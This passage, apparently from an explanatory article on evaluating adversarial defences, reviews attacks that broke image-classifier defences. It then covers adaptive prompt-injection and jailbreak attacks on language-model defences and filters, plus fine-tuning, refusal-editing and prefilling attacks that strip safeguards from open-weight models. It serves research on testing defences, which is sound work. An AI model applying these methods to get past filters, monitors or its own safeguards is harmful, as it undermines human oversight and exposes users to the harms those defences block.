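To find such changes, Athalye and colleagues run the picture through the cleaner and classifier as usual, but when they compute the gradient they pretend that the cleaner leaves its input unchanged. In symbols, if *g* is the cleaner and *f* the classifier, they use

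$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

where *x̂* is the current picture. In the example, the attacker asks which way the loss would rise if the value of 96 that the classifier sees were to change. If the answer is up, the attacker moves the original value from 107 to 109, then 111, then 113. The first two steps have no effect, but after the third, the cleaner's output jumps to 128.

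Treating the picture as unchanged is a reasonable approximation because a cleaner has to leave an ordinary picture looking much the same, or the classifier would no longer recognise it. Individual steps may be slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and it also works with other substitutes for the cleaner. The attacker still has to see what the real cleaner does to each picture, because using the substitute for the whole calculation, instead of only for the gradient, made the attack far weaker or useless on the defences where they compared the two.

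They attacked the input transformations with BPDA, adding averaging for those that were also random. This reduced the classifier's accuracy with the strongest transformation from over 60% to 0%. They could also make the classifier give whichever wrong label they chose.

Thermometer encoding fails in a similar way. With ten levels, it turns a colour value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros, and a small change has no effect unless the value crosses a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a gradual ramp when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. The designers had trained the network against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so the network had learned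 to withstand only that weak attack.

### Random gradients

Some defences make a random choice each time they process a picture. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets the right direction for that choice, but the defence will probably make a different one next time.

The random resizing defence enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position inside a border that brings it to 331. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers tried an attack on a small set of these combinations and measured an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

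An attacker can sample the combinations instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues drew new random combinations at each step and averaged the gradients, which estimates the direction that raises the loss on average. This method is called Expectation over Transformation. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

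Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to break stochastic activation pruning, once the attackers had also fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. The defence's original tests had used only one step along one random gradient.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The third cause is a long chain of calculations, which can make the computed effect of the input on the loss too small or too large to show the attacker which way to change the input. To find this effect, the attacker multiplies together the effects of all the steps in between. If each of 100 steps halves the effect of a change, the product is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the product is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

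PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both work this way, because each searches for a cleaner version of the picture and classifies that version. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. The defence looks for the *z* whose picture is closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. Defense-GAN assumed that the generator could not make adversarial examples.

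Athalye and colleagues searched directly among those pictures by varying *z*. A perfect version of the defence would leave any picture from the generator unchanged, so they no longer had to compute a gradient through the defence's long search. They found an adversarial example for every digit they tried, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

These examples refuted the designers' theory but didn't break the defence as built, which only approximates the search for the closest picture and moved the adversarial examples enough to make them harmless. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the digits, so they counted Defense-GAN as only partly broken. The remaining 55% is an upper bound on the defence's robustness, and some of it comes from the inaccuracy of the search. BPDA was much more effective against PixelDefend,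 where it reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

A gradient can also vanish in an ordinary network that is too confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the usual loss as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the network's raw score for label *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it derives from the scores. If the network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and rounds the others to 0, every term is zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single label. On one CIFAR10 classifier, an improved gradient attack using the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, but the same kind of attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores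 reduced it to 41.16%. The designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled, but someone who ran only the first attack would have nearly doubled the figure.

### Five warning signs

Designers can mask gradients without intending to, so Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect the search:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack should be able to do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum.
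2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. Black-box attacks often don't use the defended model's gradient, so if they do better despite their more limited access, the gradient is probably misleading.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or turn every picture the same grey.
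4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. If 100,000 random changes within the limit include one that works, a search with a useful gradient should have found one too.
5. Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one did, and many more.

In each case, the tester knows in advance which attack should do better. If that attack does worse, it has missed adversarial examples that exist.

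Some of the designers' own results contained these signs of a weak attack, but the designers took them as evidence of a strong defence. Thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. An attack with no limit on how much it could change a picture fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN on fewer than 5% of pictures.

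### When a defence passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not catch every case of masked gradients. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, arguing that if a defence showed none of the signs, its robustness could not come from masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers as examples of this trend and gives a counterexample.

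Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had run the five checks and found none of the signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet categories and attacked both with ten steps of projected gradient descent. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and a network with noise kept 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost ten points.

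Then they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The same happened with all five versions of the defence they trained this way, at both limits they tried. The noise had made adversarial examples harder to find but had left more pictures vulnerable to them.

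Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but they don't claim that the longer list would reveal every flaw. A defence that shows any of the signs needs to be tested with a better attack, but the absence of signs doesn't rule out a flaw that these five comparisons don't reveal.

### Why adversarial training held

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken were both forms of adversarial training. The cascade version had a reported accuracy of only 16%. Mądry and colleagues had reported about 46% for their version under a limit twice as large, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, so their attacks did no better than the designers' own.

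During training, Mądry and colleagues run seven steps of projected gradient descent against the current network on each batch of pictures, then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Unlike the seven broken defences, this training adds no rounding, random choice or long search between the picture and the label. The attacker can still compute a useful gradient, and the attack finds adversarial examples for about half the pictures.

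Adversarial training can still mask gradients. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step attack and a large limit on the size of the changes, it learned to handle the narrow set of altered pictures that this attack produces, but had no robustness against projected gradient descent. The attack used in training must be strong, and the one used for the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding was also too weak.

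Madry and colleagues also tested their defence better. Athalye and colleagues note that Madry's group had run all the checks for the five signs of obfuscated gradients. The group had also released its code and invited others to attack its networks. It conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent.

Later results mostly fit that conjecture. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the released CIFAR10 network and lowered its accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of several other defences by more than 30 percentage points. Some defences whose designers had claimed better results than Mądry and colleagues turned out to be much less robust.

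At 44% accuracy, an attacker can still get the wrong label on more than half the pictures. Researchers have since improved on that result, mostly by refining adversarial training and using larger networks and more data. The best CIFAR10 result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures defended classifiers with AutoAttack, was 65.87% in late 2020, with the limit at 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary network scored 0.00%. In April 2026 the best result was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained in 2024 with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first.

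This robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, the ten most robust CIFAR10 models label an average of 93.65% of unaltered pictures correctly, nearly six percentage points below the best ordinary model. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that a network trained against attacks that cap the change to each colour value has only limited robustness to attacks with a different kind of cap.

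Masked gradients can still distort the top of the leaderboard. A defence called MeanSparse takes the network by Bartoldson and colleagues and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, apparently a new record. An attack using BPDA then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, and RobustBench now ranks MeanSparse second. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still reports 75.28% as the result of the most robust model.

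## Have defences for language models been tested any better?

Language-model defences have mostly been tested less well than image defences. Designers of image defences had usually at least run an attack that searched for weaknesses in their own classifier. Nasr and colleagues found that many designers of language-model defences instead tried a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on earlier models. Others ran an automated search, but gave it a small budget and did not adapt it to the defence.

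In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported new attacks on twelve published defences. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr's group later published the work at the academic security conference USENIX Security 2026. Earlier in 2025, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues re-tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past each one more than half the time.

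### The attack loop

In every attack in Nasr and colleagues' study, the attacker repeatedly proposes some inputs, scores each one, selects the promising ones, and uses them to decide what to propose next. The group ran this loop in four ways.

With white-box access, a program can use gradients to choose which words to change. This is much less reliable for text than for pictures, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The researchers used it against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking language model makes five attempts in a row and receives the system's response and a score after each. The researchers then adjust the attacking model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. In the search version, those parameters stay fixed, and the attacking model rewrites the better attempts from a growing collection, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.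 In the last version, the attackers were people competing for prizes.

For each defence, the group picked the attacks it thought most likely to work. It also checked the successes by hand, since automated judges make mistakes.

### Twelve defences

The simplest defences change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and adds an instruction to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both work against crude injections, which succeed by distracting the model from its task, but do little against an injection that presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, the benchmark's own fixed attack had a success rate as low as 1%, while the search succeeded more than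 95% of the time against both defences. A third defence, RPO, adds a passage that its designers had optimised to block known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it on 98% of harmful requests, and the gradient attack did so on 96%.

Other designers train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore instructions that appear in data. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search achieved 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every request and against StruQ in every case the group tried.

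Adversarial training had held up much better for image classifiers than for language models. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks used in training. The language-model defences had been trained mainly on weak attacks or ones prepared in advance, rather than on new attacks made against the model during training.

Filters, which use a second model to block suspicious inputs or outputs, are appealing because the main model needs no changes. The group tested four: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. The attacking program could see the filter's confidence score after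 each attempt, which an outsider might not be able to do.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an injection if the model fails to repeat the key. An attack using reinforcement learning got past this check in every case and made the main model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

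MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material probably caused it. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. Given the full design, it found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the design, so 95% is the figure to use, though a 76% success rate would already have broken the defence.

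Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use these figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the figures measure different things: 100% for Circuit Breakers is the share of harmful requests the model answered, and 71% for PIGuard is the share of simulated office scenarios in which the attack succeeded. They also aimed to show that the original tests were misleading, rather than to measure each defence precisely.

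### What a fixed list of attacks measures

Eight of the twelve defences were tested on AgentDojo, and the results for individual models are more informative than the headline figures. The table gives attack success rates on 80 scenarios for two main models. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of users' tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table omits MetaSecAlign because it is itself a main model.

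| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
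| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every scenario without any defence, so a designer who added a useless defence and ran the standard test would have measured a perfect score. But the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

The 1% figure for Spotlighting partly reflects the model it was added to, MetaSecAlign, which on its own allowed the fixed attack to succeed only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even the fixed attack would have shown that it gave little protection there.

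Some of the defences may have helped a little. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome this resistance, but they didn't test this. With Gemini, PIGuard also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half.

A fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness partly because attacks are published when they work on current models, and developers then train later models to resist them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by mid-2025 the static injection benchmarks were no longer difficult for the leading models.

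The problem is worse when the designer has trained the defence on similar attacks. Suppose a designer collects 1,000 known injections, trains a filter on 800 and tests it on the other 200. If all 1,000 use the same five strategies, the test measures how well the filter recognises those five. That is a sound way to estimate how the filter will perform on similar attacks, but an attacker can use a sixth strategy. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of variety as a main reason why defences trained on generated attacks remain brittle. Its tests took the worst static and the worst adaptive result for each of several defences. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are far smaller than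 most of those in Nasr and colleagues' study, so how much a static test overstates a defence's robustness depends heavily on the model and the attacker.

Sometimes testing a defence on a different fixed list of attacks is enough to expose its weakness. Attention Tracker, which detects prompt injections, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-test in which it missed 69% of the injections in another collection. It missed all of them after a trivial change to the attack.

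### Five hundred people

Image researchers rarely needed human attackers, because a simple program could find adversarial examples far better than any person. But in 2025, people were better than programs at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote text to plant in an AgentDojo scenario, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text. Nobody told them whether a defence was present. Participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

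The people and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of the program. Its results varied a good deal from run to run, so several runs might have done much better. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Still, the search missed working attacks in nearly a third of the cases, so anyone relying on it alone would have overestimated the defences.

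The share of submissions that succeeded is less useful. In the PromptGuard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the filter on and 9.3% with it off. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed greatly in skill, and the scoring rewarded resubmitting a successful attack in a shorter form, which increased the number of successes.

### JBShield

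JBShield's designers ran an adaptive attack on their jailbreak defence and reported that the attack never succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested the defence again on the same model and obtained success rates of up to 53.4% against JBShield's detector.

The JBShield detector reads the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. It gives one score for how closely they resemble the numbers for harmful requests and another for how closely they resemble those for known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one of them below its threshold.

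Derya and Sunar assumed an attacker with white-box access to the model and the defence, who adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and can refine the string over up to 600 steps. Their first attack, on 100 requests, was designed only to stop the model refusing, and at best 6.1% of the resulting prompts both evaded the detector and drew a harmful reply. An attack that only lowered the harmfulness score reached 50.0%. The final attack combined the two aims and reached 53.4%, although the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time.

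These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no usable prompt. The second attack produced 94 prompts and the final one 88, so each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. By that count, the more elaborate attack did no better. JBShield also has a second stage, which alters the model's internal numbers when either score is high. Against the complete system, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

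JBShield's designers had not described their own adaptive attack in detail or released its code, so Derya and Sunar could not find out why that attack had failed. If they had stopped after their own first attempt, they would have seemed to confirm the designers' result that the defence was strong.

They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. For each prompt, it measures the model's tendency to refuse at several layers and positions, which gives 15 numbers, and flags the prompt if their combination is unusual. To get past it, an attacker has to suppress the refusal while keeping all 15 numbers looking normal, and Derya and Sunar think these aims conflict. In their tests, a prompt from the attack that beat JBShield looked more unusual than an ordinary prompt 99% of the time. When they attacked the new defence with full knowledge of it, their best attack succeeded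 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

This is a better test than most new defences get, but the designers ran it themselves, on one fairly small model. JBShield's designers had also tested their own defence before someone else attacked it. Derya and Sunar cite work in which attackers got past other detectors based on the same statistical measure of unusualness.

More designers now attempt something similar. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who knows its algorithm and settings. The filter withstood the attack better than rival defences did, but this was one attack design, and Derya and Sunar needed more than one to beat JBShield. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against static injections. It also reports an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations every attempt scored exactly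 zero, so the scores could not guide the program towards better attempts. The paper does not present the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and leaves the question open.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. An attacker can then leave out any filter and change the model itself. A common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. A short session is often enough to stop a model from refusing requests. Two groups announced safeguards that were meant to withstand fine-tuning.

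RepNoise pushes the model's internal representation of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its designers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The other safeguard, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that these attacks fail. One version was meant to keep a model from recovering knowledge useful for making weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR as the first method to remain robust in the paper's rigorous tests, which included 28 attacks.

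Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first repeated the designers' attacks with the published models, the original code and the same settings, but ran each attack five times with different random choices. For RepNoise, they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. At two of the three training speeds, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

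For TAR, they repeated three attacks and measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%. TAR's designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the best of five runs, each attack raised the score above 60%, close to what it was before the safeguard. The designers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so the difference came from running unreliable attacks too few times, not from misreporting. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single run will fail 80% of the time, and five runs will all fail about 33% of the time.

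Qi and colleagues also investigated why some runs failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning a TAR model produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. When they changed the settings to steady the start of training, the attack worked consistently. As with masked gradients in image classifiers, the safeguard had obstructed one search method without removing what the attacker was looking for. The model recovered much of its score after training on material that TAR was designed to leave alone, which suggests that the dangerous knowledge had remained in the model. For an early version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised the score from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning.

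The 28 attacks were also less varied than the number suggests, because 20 of them used the same method on the same data with different settings. The headline result was an average over all 28, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. TAR's designers had found that fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters largely defeated the safeguard, but this hardly affected their overall claim.

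Qi and colleagues kept to the threat models the designers had chosen, so their results are breaks in the strict sense. They acknowledge that the safeguards may still make attacks harder. They recommend narrower claims, and give the example of safes rated to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own models with TAR and with a newer safeguard called SEAM, then attacked them without fine-tuning. One attack edits out the internal signal associated with refusal, and the other supplies the first words of a compliant answer. On one collection of harmful requests, the first attack raised the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM from 2% to 73%. With TAR it rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for a model with neither safeguard. TAR therefore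 gave some protection, but how much is uncertain, because on another collection the paper gives two different figures, 33% and 77%, for what it describes as the same attack on TAR.

TAR and SEAM were presented as defences against fine-tuning, so these attacks don't refute that claim. But the attacks show that the threat model left out easier methods that a real attacker would probably try first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism of research on these safeguards.

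### Defences that held

The leading models have themselves become much harder to attack. In 2026 Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that injections from a large public contest for human attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then tried a stronger automated attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, which reliably succeeded against models that had looked robust in the contest. When they used a more capable model as the attacker, every target's resistance fell significantly. Success was easier in this test because the researchers had turned off the protections that surround Gemini in use, and the attacker only had to trigger an irrelevant action, not a harmful one.

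Few defences have passed an independent adaptive test. One that has is Progent, a program that checks each action an agent attempts against a set of rules and blocks whatever the rules don't allow. An injection may still fool the model, but the attacker gains nothing unless the rules permit the resulting action. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

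They describe this as one small data point, and the adaptive attack's lower success rate is a reason for caution. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the old attacks, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The adaptive attack they tested did worse than that, so it was probably not a strong one. Narisetty and colleagues used a single template and left a more powerful, automatically optimised attack for future work.

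*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test. An automated attacker, which revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The attacker extracted all three secrets from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they had only their default safety settings, and it took the first two models' secrets within ten rounds. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary program code that examined each reply before the user received it, and no secret got past it in 15,000 attacks.

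The 15,000 attempts came from one attacking system, so they may have missed weaknesses that another system would find. The task also suits this defence unusually well. A program that has been given a secret can search for it in a reply, but nobody can give it a list of every harmful answer a chatbot might write or every email an assistant ought not to send. Nasr and colleagues had left out another group of defences, in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen.

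## What makes an attack a fair test of a defence?

JBShield's designers ran an adaptive attack on their own defence and missed the weakness that other researchers later found. Designers of defences for image classifiers had already had the same problem. Almost none of them tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these better tests had led to robust defences. They attacked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each under the threat model its designers had chosen, and got past all thirteen.

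Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, before they knew the results, and published every attempt. All the designers who replied agreed that the attacks worked. Most of the defended classifiers were no more robust than comparable undefended ones, though a few kept part of their claimed robustness. The attacks used only well-known techniques.

Calling an attack adaptive therefore doesn't guarantee that it would find a weakness.

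### Where the adaptive tests went wrong

Some designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without asking what needed to change. One defence, Mixup Inference, blends each picture with several others and averages the classifier's answers. Its designers tested it by averaging several adversarial examples made with a standard attack, and the classifier kept about 57% accuracy. But the standard attack worked badly against the defence, and averaging its examples was unlikely to produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in their gradient calculation and sampled new pictures to blend in at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

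Other designers stopped their attacks too soon. One group combined several networks, trained to differ in how they rated the wrong labels, and reported 48.4% accuracy after an attack of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues used the same code but tripled the step size, which alone reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times from different random starting points brought it to 7%. They then used an attack that begins with a misclassified picture far from the original and moves towards it, and after a few repetitions accuracy was 0%. The designers had tried many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical.

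A mistake in the code can also make an attack fail. One of the thirteen defences protected a speech recogniser by checking whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matched the beginning of the full transcript. The designers tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. Their version sometimes failed even with no limit on how much noise it could add, which shows that something had gone wrong. They had not released its code, so nobody could find the mistake. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote the attack themselves, it succeeded every time. It changed the sound wave by a median of 46 levels out of 65,536, compared with 41 for attacks on the undefended recogniser.

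### From a design to an attack

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they arrived at each attack, including the attempts that failed, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack. They first read each defence's paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, and then read its code, which sometimes revealed weaknesses that the paper did not mention.

One defence used many small networks, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the picture, and chose the label whose pattern of answers matched best. Its designers reported 57% accuracy with the usual limit on changes, and nearly 40% when each colour value could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom should nearly always succeed, so the second figure was a warning sign of a masked gradient, though the designers cited the drop in accuracy as evidence that they had *not* masked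 it. In the code, Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of operations, including two logarithms, that made the gradient numerically unstable. When they attacked the networks without those operations, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also aimed at each wrong label in turn, from five random starting points each.

A complicated defence may have only one or two parts that matter. Another of the thirteen defences scored each possible label by combining four quantities, and standard attacks had little success against the combined score. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four quantities and found that three hardly differed from one label to another. When they attacked only the fourth, the classifier's accuracy fell below 5%.

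The next step is to choose the objective, the number that the search is meant to raise. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many designers had used inconsistent objectives, so even a perfect search could have reached the highest value without fooling the defence.

One defence paired a classifier with ten detectors, one per label. When the classifier labels a picture "cat", the cat detector checks the picture and can reject it. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the classifier calls it a cat. To get the picture accepted, the attacker must also raise the cat detector's score. But once the classifier was wrong, the attack the designers used to test the defence raised the score of whichever detector scored highest, apart from the dog detector. If that was the ship detector, the attack used up its permitted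 changes making the picture look like a ship, which did nothing to get it past the cat detector.

For each of the nine wrong labels, Tramèr and colleagues got the classifier to give that label and then raised the score of the matching detector. They kept the best of the nine results. The attack cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%, and cut the accuracy of a second version, which used only the detectors, from 55% to 37%. They had expected the defence to survive, since its designers seemed to have done everything right.

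Tramèr and colleagues also started each time with the simplest attack they could think of, and added to it only if it failed. It is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed. One group of designers had written an adaptive attack that combined four aims in a single objective, and such a search can make progress on one aim but not the other three. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defence in two stages. They made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original picture until it passed both of the defence's checks.

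These are habits rather than rules. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence in which three networks vote. They knowingly used an inconsistent objective, the average of the three networks' outputs, because it was quick to try. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better objective.

### The Odds Are Odd

One of the thirteen cases shows why the objective matters. *The Odds Are Odd* (2019) describes a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how the classifier's scores change. The defence relies on the assumption that noise barely affects the scores of an ordinary picture but greatly changes those of an adversarial example. The paper reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR10 when each pixel could be changed by up to 8 levels out of 255.

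Let *y* be the label that the classifier gives to picture *x*, let *i* be any other label, and let *z* stand for the classifier's scores. The defence measures how far the lead of *y* over *i* shrinks when it adds noise δ:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big)}_{\text{lead without noise}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}$$

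If the lead shrinks by more than a set threshold for any *i*, the defence rejects the picture.

Suppose the threshold is 5. An ordinary picture might have a lead of 8 without noise and 7 with it, a drop of 1, so the defence accepts it. Projected gradient descent pushes the wrong label's score as high as it can, so it might produce a lead of 40 that falls to 25 with noise. The drop is 15, so the defence rejects the picture. Other attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They might produce a lead of 0.1 that becomes a deficit of 6 with noise. The drop is 6.1, so the defence rejects this picture too. Projected gradient descent fails because it makes the classifier too confident, and the other attacks fail because they leave the picture too close to being classified differently.

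The designers did run an adaptive attack, which combined projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise. The averaging makes the wrong label more likely to persist when the defence adds noise. But the attack was still designed to make the classifier as confident as possible, so the wrong label's lead without noise remained abnormally large.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example would have to resemble an ordinary picture in both respects. They took an ordinary picture *x<sub>t</sub>* from another category, such as a cat, and looked for a permitted change to the dog picture that would give it the same scores as the cat. In symbols, they minimised

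$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

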